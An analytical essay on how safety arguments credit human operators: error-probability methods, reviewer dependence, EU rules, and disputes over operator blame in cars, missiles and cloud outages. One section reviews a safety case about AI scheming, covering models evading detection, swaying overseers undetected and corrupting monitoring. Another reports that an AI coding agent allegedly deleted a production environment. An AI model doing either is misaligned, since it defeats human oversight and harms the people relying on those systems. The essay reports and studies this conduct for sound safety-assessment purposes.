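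Making bleeds as rare in a one-off test as they are in real work would be impractical. Only one unflagged scan in 182 contains a bleed, so a test with 299 bleeds would require about 54,000 scans, or six years of the department's unflagged scans. To find out how radiologists perform in routine work, the hospital has to test them during that work. A one-off test with frequent bleeds can still measure what they can do when they expect to find something. If they miss a bleed even then, better attention probably won't help, and the hospital should consider training or a clearer image.

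### Covert faults in live work

Airports test screeners with "threat image projection". Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. This records hits and misses during normal shifts and gives screeners quick feedback. It also makes targets less rare, which may keep screeners searching for longer.

Each year, the hospital could take 50 old scans with bleeds that the tool missed and add them to its unflagged list. About one unflagged scan in 92 would then contain a bleed instead of one in 182, so bleeds would remain rare. If radiologists caught all 50, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 6%. If six similar hospitals pooled their results, they would have 300 trials within a year, though the trials would still not be fully independent.

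Covert tests have several costs:

- A planted fault can do real harm if it escapes. Somebody might act on a false patient's scan, and a planted command must be unable to run. The hospital needs software that reveals the test as soon as the radiologist signs the report, and removes the case from clinical records.
- Real patients wait while radiologists read planted scans. At three minutes each, 50 scans take only two and a half hours a year, but one of them may delay an urgent case.
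- Operators may dismiss a real emergency as a test. They may also learn to recognise planted cases, for example by an old date format, and then the results would flatter them again.
- Staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

Monitoring can also distort the behaviour it measures. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described students using an AI-based system for surgical training who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally, which harmed their training. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. A radiologist who fears the planted scans might report every doubtful shadow as a bleed, which would raise the hit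 rate but send more patients for needless treatment. Recording false alarms would reveal this over-reporting.

The hospital could reduce these problems by telling staff that planted scans exist but not when they will appear, and by using the results only to assess the department as a whole. Scoring individuals would add little. If 12 radiologists share 50 planted scans a year, each sees about four, and even a perfect record on four scans is compatible with a miss rate of 53%.

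## How much a safety argument can rely on a trained person

When a test is too small to show how often operators fail, an assessor can estimate the rate with human reliability analysis, a family of methods that engineers developed largely for nuclear power plants. These methods produce a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on a given occasion. Analysts enter this probability into a model of the whole plant, along with the failure rates of pumps and valves, and calculate how likely an accident is.

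### How SPAR-H arrives at a number

One widely used method is SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) set it out in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, a handbook also known by its report number, NUREG/CR-6883. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, divides the calculation into five steps:

1. Classify the task. Diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it, has a base error probability of 0.01. Action, such as opening a valve, has a base of 0.001.
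2. Rate eight factors that affect how well people perform.
3. Multiply the base by the number that goes with each rating.
4. Increase the result if an earlier failure makes this one more likely.
5. Raise the result to 0.00001 if it is lower than that.

The table gives the multipliers for four of the factors. The other four are complexity, procedures, fitness for duty and work processes.

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis |
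|---|---|
| Experience and training | Low 10; nominal 1; high 0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading 50; poor 10; nominal 1; good 0.5 |
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; nominal 1; extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme 5; high 2; nominal 1 |

Suppose operators have to recognise that a tank is draining, but its gauge has stuck at "full". If all other factors are nominal, the misleading gauge multiplies the error probability by 50, from 0.01 to 0.5, so the operators would miss the problem half the time. Excellent training alone lowers that probability to 0.25, while repairing the gauge alone returns it to 0.01. Doing both lowers it to 0.005.

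Training therefore appears to help most where the design is worst. The course prevents 25 failures in 100 events with the broken gauge, but only one in 200 events after the repair. A manager who counted prevented errors could conclude that the course was very successful and leave the gauge broken.

SPAR-H also gives no credit for ordinary training. Its nominal rating already assumes more than six months of experience or training, so a safety case that claims only that operators are trained gets a multiplier of 1. The high rating is for people with extensive knowledge and practice across a wide range of scenarios. SPAR-H treats diagnosis errors as ten times as likely when training is inadequate, which gives a company much more reason to bring weak operators up to standard than to improve good ones.

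Simple multiplication breaks down when several conditions are bad. Add barely adequate time (10) and high stress (2) to the stuck gauge (50), and the multipliers come to 1,000, which would make the error probability 10. For cases with three or more adverse factors, the handbook uses a correction that keeps the result below 1. If B is the base and M is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = (B × M) ÷ (B × (M − 1) + 1)

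This gives an error probability of 0.91 for the stressed operators with a stuck gauge. Excellent training lowers it only to 0.83. Repairing the gauge instead leaves two adverse factors, so the simple formula applies again and gives 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2.

### Where the multipliers come from

These results are only as reliable as the evidence for the multipliers behind them. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) acknowledged that the handbook does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Most derive from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. Swain and Guttmann had some data but relied largely on expert judgement. The factor of 50 for a misleading interface is therefore an informed opinion that such interfaces are very dangerous, and is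 not based on a comparison of plants with and without misleading gauges.

Nobody has calibrated the multipliers for AI either, and it is not obvious how to apply them. None of the eight factors covers how often an automated aid is right. Skitka's students missed 3% of events without an aid, and 41% of the events their aid failed to announce. An analyst who looked at the gauges, which were always correct, would rate the interface as nominal and predict an error rate of about 1%. Another analyst might treat the silent aid as a misleading display and predict 50%, much closer to the 41% observed. The handbook gives no firm basis for choosing between these ratings before the experiment.

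The multiplier for training is just as hard to transfer. In the Berlin experiment, practice with planted misses cut failures at the first real miss more than fourfold but did not reduce errors after a wrong diagnosis, and SPAR-H would use the same number for both results.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, is more optimistic about using existing methods. Analysts have to account for the new kinds of failure that digital controls and automation can introduce, but Bye doubts that AI will add more. On this view, the person's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers built it, so methods that start from the person should still work.

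That is a reasonable defence of the questions analysts must ask when they use SPAR-H. An engineer who supervises a coding agent can be stressed, short of time or faced with a misleading screen, just as a reactor operator can. But it doesn't show that 0.01 is the right base error probability for the engineer. Bye, like Bainbridge, asks whether people who only monitor will lose their skills. If they do, 0.01 is too low for the people whose error probability most needs to be accurate.

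### Two reviewers who miss the same thing

Companies often respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding another. If each misses 10% of errors, the share that gets past both is 1% (10% × 10%) only when their misses are independent. Dependence is the tendency of two checks to fail on the same case, and THERP has a formula for each of five levels of it. In the table, P is the second reviewer's usual miss rate.

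| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | If P is 10% | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, more than five times as many errors get past both reviewers as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The second reviewer's skill also makes little difference. If a course cut that reviewer's usual miss rate from 10% to 1%, the share of errors getting past both would fall only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Making the two reviewers independent, without training either, would cut that share to 1%.

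SPAR-H uses the same formulas. To choose a level of dependence, an analyst considers whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. If the same crew does both tasks in quick succession at the same location, the analyst assumes complete dependence and gives the second task no credit. In a chain of checks, the analyst must assume at least high dependence for a fourth failure in a row, so a fourth approver could catch at most half of the errors that reach them.

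Those criteria suit a control room better than a radiology reading room, because two reviewers can miss the same error even when they work separately. Suppose 80% of errors are easy to see and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 42%. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if neither influences the other, both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, rather than 1% (10% of 10%), because both tend to fail on the hard errors. Separating the reviewers wouldn't change this, but giving one of them different information might, such as last year's scan or the results of a software test.

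At the hospital with the bleed tool, how many missed bleeds a second reader would find depends on the level of dependence between the readers. Each year, the radiologists miss 20 of the 50 bleeds that the tool doesn't flag. Suppose a second reader also misses 40% of such bleeds. If the readers' errors are independent, the second reader misses 8 of the 20 and finds 12. Under high dependence, the second reader misses 14 and finds only 6 for the same salary.

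An assessor can sometimes measure dependence instead of choosing a level. In Anthropic's study of approvals, testers approved 95% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed, close to the 93% that THERP's formula for high dependence would give. The hospital could measure dependence by having second readers review scans with known bleeds, then comparing their miss rate on the bleeds the first reader found with their miss rate on those the first reader missed.

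### Human oversight in a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety argument can depend heavily on people without giving them any error probability. Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that it could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument concerns human oversight:

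1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies.
2. Google DeepMind will oversee the model at least as well as companies oversee employees.
3. The model could therefore cause severe harm only if it were as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled people.
4. Tests indicate that it is not.

The safety case also argues that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't understand it well enough.

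*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and structuring it clearly, but objected to what they called the case's unjustified reliance on human oversight.

The reviewers found that the safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, what those people could veto, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down. Without these details, an analyst using SPAR-H could not rate the available time or the interface. The reviewers also rejected the comparison between a model and an employee. A model can work faster than its overseers and produce more than they can read. Many copies with the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's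 behaviour) may all fail in the same way, which is another case of dependence.

People are also vulnerable to automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model, according to Barrett and colleagues. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. If AI helps write the monitoring and logging systems that people use to oversee later models, the overseers may be relying on evidence that an earlier model has corrupted.

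The reviewers' historical examples vary more in relevance. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. But Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, while Phuong and colleagues were writing about sabotage. The reviewers' third example, Société Générale, fits better because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid positions that cost it billions of euros in 2008. However, he had learned the bank's controls in an earlier job there, so the case doesn't show that an unskilled saboteur would have succeeded.

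A simpler reason to doubt the premise about employees is that most of them don't want to destroy their companies. Successful sabotage may be rare more because of their intentions than because of oversight. A misaligned model would lack those intentions, so the record of human employees can't show how well the same oversight would work against it.

Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. Its safety case already covers several of the objections. In it, Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm and face weaker oversight, especially if it submits large volumes of code. Economic incentives, they add, could also weaken oversight. They consider these problems important but expect the argument to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that an open problem needs an estimate of the risk it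 leaves and a reason for accepting that risk, and that the safety case provides neither.

That criticism is fair if the safety case was meant to justify deploying a model, but less damaging if it was meant as research, and the reviewers could not tell which it was. They also say that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They suggest repairs that would be useful to any developer, which are to measure how well reviewers and monitors perform against an adversary in realistic conditions, show that the layers of oversight are independent, and limit the safety claim to places where that oversight exists.

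### Human involvement under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, one way for a system to count as high-risk, and so face strict rules, is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" under this route. The classification depends on what the system is for, so a tool that ranks job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every ranking.

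The Act allows exemptions for systems in these areas that do only limited work, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for a person's assessment or improving something a person has already finished. The European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a system's task is limited. But a provider can't get an exemption just by requiring human involvement, and systems that profile people can't be exempted. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, gives examples from the draft. Software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify, whereas software that scores applicants' answers is high-risk.

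A careful supervisor does make a tool safer, but the law should not exempt a system from the high-risk class because its provider promises human oversight. The provider classifies the system before selling it, when it usually can't know how careful the supervisors will be. The exemption would also remove the duty to make that oversight work, because the Act's requirements for effective oversight and competent overseers apply to high-risk systems.

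Some professionals object on grounds of accountability. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that 16 arbitration bodies wrote to the Commission in July 2026, warning that the draft could put duties on the wrong parties and obscure who is accountable for decisions made with AI. Their concern is legitimate, but being accountable for a decision doesn't make a person likely to get it right. Tan (2026) similarly notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a person's recorded acceptance of an AI's work gives the work authority but doesn't establish that it is correct.

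The guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 July. The bleed tool's status also doesn't depend on the paragraphs on Annex III, because the tool falls under the Act's separate route for regulated products.

### Numerical credit or qualitative judgement

An assessor can credit an operator numerically, by entering an error probability in the safety case, or explain in words why the operator should catch a mistake. A statement like "the engineer will probably notice" could mean anything from 60% to 99%, and nobody can check it. With SPAR-H, if one analyst rates a display as poor and another rates it as misleading, the error probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, and the analysts can inspect the display to see which rating fits. Assessors can also use numbers to compare remedies. SPAR-H's multipliers would have to be badly wrong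 for training to look better than repairing the stuck gauge.

A number can look better supported than it is. A pump's failure rate may come from thousands of recorded starts, while the operator's comes from a table of expert opinions about a different industry. Once an analyst has multiplied the two, the result doesn't show which one had weak evidence. Tan therefore declines to put different kinds of assurance on a common scale. Tan's demonstration was the design of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program passed all 23 automatic checks of the part's geometry. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, which an overall score would have hidden. The stress criteria therefore went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as passed.

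Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single estimate, and it shows how much the safety argument depends on the person, which a safety case diagram with a box labelled "human approval" does not. Suppose the coding agent attempts 120 destructive commands a year and a classifier lets through 11% of them, or about 13. If an engineer reviews those 13 and misses 1%, SPAR-H's base error rate for diagnosis, one command will get through about every eight years. If the engineer does no better than Anthropic's testers did on commands the classifier had missed, about 12 will get through every year.

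If the risk is acceptable at both ends of the range, the company doesn't need a better estimate of the engineer's error rate. If it is acceptable only at the favourable end, the company is relying on the engineer and needs evidence about that engineer's task, from a test large enough to support the claim. Until then, the prudent course is to calculate the risk as if the engineer caught nothing.

The company can usually be that strict, because it can give the agent a copy of the database, so that the safety of the original hardly depends on the engineer's error rate. Bye suggests a similar approach to AI in nuclear plants, in which the safety claim can rest on conventional systems that run in parallel with the AI. The hospital has no equivalent. Someone has to read the scans the tool doesn't flag, and almost any tool of this kind would be unacceptable if the hospital assumed that its radiologists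 caught nothing. It therefore has to give them some credit, which it should base on the share of planted bleeds they find during ordinary work, not on a multiplier for training. It should assume high dependence between a second reader and the first until it has measured a lower level.

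## When an accident is blamed on the operator

If a safety argument relies on an operator to catch a mistake and the mistake gets through, the company can say that the operator failed. This is often true, but it doesn't show that the system was safe enough. "Operator error", or a phrase like it, has come up in disputes over crashes of Tesla cars, the shooting down of aircraft by US missile crews and an outage at Amazon that involved an AI coding agent. In each case, an assessor would want to know what the operator did, what training they had, which safeguard was missing and what changed afterwards.

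### A Tesla driver who dropped his phone

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

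McGee accepted that he had driven badly. He told the emergency services that he hadn't been looking, and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

Tesla trained McGee only in writing, with an electronic manual, which he may or may not have read, and a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel that appeared each time he switched on automatic steering. More information of this kind might not have helped, because McGee already knew that noticing stop signs was his job. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can know that he is responsible and still believe that the car will handle a hazard, and reminding him of his responsibility does not change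 that belief.

According to the manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. He could also easily reset its checks on his attention. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of the feature.

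The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It is less clear whether it should have braked, since the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off emergency braking, and the plaintiffs' own expert never firmly concluded that it should have.

### 956 crashes and a recall

McGee might have been an unusually careless driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for a wider pattern in 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

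Investigators found that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to tell. In the 135 incidents where they examined drivers' reactions, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, so the same crash can be described as driver inattention or as a failure of the safeguard against it.

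NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining automation that drivers could use very freely with a weak system for keeping them engaged. Other carmakers' driver monitoring also fell short in the IIHS tests. Tesla's design made it harder for drivers to take part in steering, because correcting it by hand switched automatic steering off. In the other cars NHTSA tested, automatic steering paused and then resumed. In 111 crashes, drivers appear to have accidentally switched off automatic steering while the car kept controlling its speed.

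NHTSA found that attentive drivers would have avoided a recurring type of crash, and that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers attentive. The investigation can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because nobody has a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

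In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every US model with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that the update came with no training or certification, only a written summary that drivers could ignore.

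According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. That figure measures only installation. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked, citing 20 crashes after the update. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested cars with the driver-facing camera covered, warnings began no sooner after the update than before. NHTSA also asked Tesla how it had used human behaviour to test the remedy, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. An assessor should ask the same question, because drivers had found a way around the earlier safeguard.

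### What the courts decided

Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to stay ready to intervene, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). In the Key Largo case, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the "sole cause" of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom had rejected a version of this argument before the trial, ruling that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims, including one that Tesla had built the car defectively. The jury still had to decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate.

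In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered the company to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla still blames the driver's recklessness and has appealed (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so a higher court could overturn the result.

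California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that the state found the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading in December 2025, and that Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. Electrek reports that Tesla has discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the US and Canada. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, also needs a supervising driver. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of that system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal filings listed three more fatal crashes with one of the two systems on, though a system being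 on does not establish that it caused the crash.

### Two missile systems and two doctrines

Nobody could order McGee, a private customer, to take a course. Armed forces can train, certify and command their operators, so they should be better able to prevent operator error. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them, and can fire on a threat without a human command unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues found that the two services ran these similar systems very differently.

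| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in the Army's 2002 guidance | Decisions by people, even when automatic functions are on |
| Crew | Relatively inexperienced in 2003 | Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify each radar track |
| Training | Criticised as "rote drills" rather than practice in judgement | Manuals warn that identification equipment may malfunction |
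| Typical bias | Towards trusting the system | Towards trusting people |
| Well-known failure | Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003 | An airliner shot down in 1988 |

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In some of these incidents, the system was not fully automatic, and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

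The crews were poorly trained, but better training could not have made up for the system's faults. In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces the errors to faults that the Army knew about. Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly in exercises. Testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, yet nobody had corrected the fault or told trainees about it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better with so little time and information.

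Afterwards, the military upgraded the software and adjusted the displays, and an advisory board recommended giving operators more control. The Army's research laboratory also began a project on the vigilance of Patriot crews. After reviewing 20 years of the system's development, the project warned against blaming the crews too much.

### The Vincennes

More human control had not prevented an earlier disaster. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Official investigations identified human error, including the effects of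 stress, as the main cause.

On those facts alone, the error was the operators' and not the system's, but AEGIS did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator. An indicator would have made the subtraction unnecessary, while training could only have made crews more reliable at it.

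Ding describes another possible cause. AEGIS may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Nothing alerted the crew to the change. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy plane, which was descending, instead of the airliner. This reconstruction isn't certain, but if it is correct, it is inaccurate to say that the crew misread the display.

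The 153-page official report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Investigators who never mention the manufacturer are unlikely to have asked why the display lacked an indicator, although counting names is a crude measure, since any report on a shooting will discuss the person who ordered it. Government auditors who had looked at how the Navy tested AEGIS before the accident found that crews in sea trials could work out roughly when and from where the test threats would come, which the Vincennes crew could not. Decades later, the US military began moving AEGIS to continuous software updates, which should make it easier to correct a poor display once crews complain about it.

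Ding argues more generally that armed forces hear from operators too late in development, when changes are expensive. Four cases can't prove a general theory, and Ding acknowledges that all these accidents had several overlapping causes. But the cases do suggest that the right doctrine would not have been enough, since crews accepted wrong identifications in the service that encouraged them to trust the machine and overrode correct data in the service that encouraged them to trust themselves.

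### Amazon's outage

In December 2025, one region of Amazon's cloud lost a service that shows customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times and Amazon gave conflicting accounts of the cause.

The newspaper relied on anonymous Amazon employees. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, one source said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working in. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a senior employee as saying that engineers caused two outages by letting the agent resolve a problem without intervention. The employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

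Amazon replied that the cause was "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it called the claim of a second event "entirely false". It also said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual command. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

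Anonymous employees may know only part of what happened, and Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro because it sells the product. But their accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. The engineer's role could have granted too much access, and the agent could also have made a destructive choice that the role allowed. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

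Amazon's comparison with other tools is correct about access, since a person with excessive permissions can also delete an environment. But the risk also depends on how often a person or an agent would choose to delete it, and Amazon has published nothing on this. It is also unclear who made the "user error". If an administrator had set up the role and the engineer didn't know how broad it was, the engineer may not have misconfigured anything.

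Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, and the Financial Times reported that it also introduced staff training. A reviewer can catch an overly broad role or a dangerous command if they see the permissions as well as the request. The value of the review also depends on who counts as a "peer", and The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify this. Limiting the role would give more protection, because it would still work if the reviewer was in a hurry.

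A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to an internal email reported by the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off changes made with AI. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring any such sign-off. The company also said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

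On that account, the engineer made a commission error. A senior engineer might not have caught it, because a change can look sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the wiki page it is based on is out of date. Requiring sign-off would also give a few people a lot to review. If five senior engineers review the work of 40 colleagues who each make five changes a day, each reviewer gets 40 changes a day, which takes nearly seven hours at ten minutes per change. Deleting old wiki pages, or making the agent show the date of its source, would address this particular error with much less effort.

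### From "a person erred" to "the system was not at fault"

In all of these cases, somebody drew roughly the same inference:

1. The operator did something wrong.
2. If the operator had acted correctly, the accident would not have happened.
3. Therefore the operator's error caused the accident.
4. Therefore the system was not at fault.

The first premise can be false. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators were thieves than that the software was wrong. The accounting system wasn't AI, but the same thing could happen to an engineer if an AI agent's logs are the only record of who issued a command.

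The second premise can be true but unhelpful. The Patriot crew would not have shot down the Tornado if it had held fire. But the system did not give the crew the information it needed to know that it should, and holding fire against a real missile could have been fatal. Saying that operators should have acted correctly is a useful criticism only if they had a realistic way to know what was correct.

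Even if both premises are true, step 4 doesn't follow, because one accident can have several causes that each pass the same test. Benavides Leon would have lived if McGee had watched the road, but she might also have lived if Autopilot had stayed off after his first strikeout that day. To clear the system, Tesla would need a further premise, such as that nobody could have foreseen the error or that no practicable safeguard would have prevented it. The first is very hard to defend after twenty-three strikeouts.

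A manufacturer can foresee operator error more easily across a whole fleet than in a single driver. Suppose each of two million drivers has a one in 100,000 chance per year of crashing because they looked away just when the car met a hazard it couldn't handle. The manufacturer can't know which drivers will crash, but it can expect about 20 such crashes a year. A safeguard that halved that number would prevent about ten crashes a year, regardless of how much each driver was to blame.

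An operator's error can also be direct evidence against the safety assessment. Boeing's assessment of the 737 Max assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way if a new flight-control feature activated by mistake. In two fatal crashes and a near miss in 2018 and 2019, the pilots did not respond that way. If a safety case credits operators with catching a fault and they don't catch it, the assessor has to revise that credit, whether or not the operators deserve blame.

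Critics of the system have to meet the same standard of proof. The plaintiffs' experts in the Key Largo case conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from speeding up. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. The 211 frontal crashes are therefore stronger evidence than this one that better safeguards would save lives.

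"Driver error" is sometimes a good answer to the question an investigator asked. On 4 December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for accelerating suddenly. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* quotes the agency's finding that the likely cause was drivers' mistakes, such as pressing the wrong pedal. The finding is strong evidence against the electronic fault alleged in the petition, but it doesn't settle whether a different pedal layout, or software that checks whether full acceleration in a car park is intended, would prevent some of those mistakes.

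An assessor can also treat what a company changed after an accident as a clue to which safeguard had been missing. Amazon called its outage a user error and then required a second person to review access, which suggests that it did not expect better behaviour from engineers to be enough. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that a product was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. An assessor doesn't need to follow this rule, because they aren't deciding who should pay.

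### Moral crumple zones and the case for blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that an operator can absorb the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technical system and its makers. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

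The idea fits the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship had a new touch-screen steering system, and investigators concluded that its design had made the crew's errors more likely. The officers were also at fault. The captain habitually ran the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he didn't understand some of its automatic functions. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. Ding reports that nobody held the system's developers accountable, although the Navy later had them add physical throttles to prevent errors like the crew's. Crews had said that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

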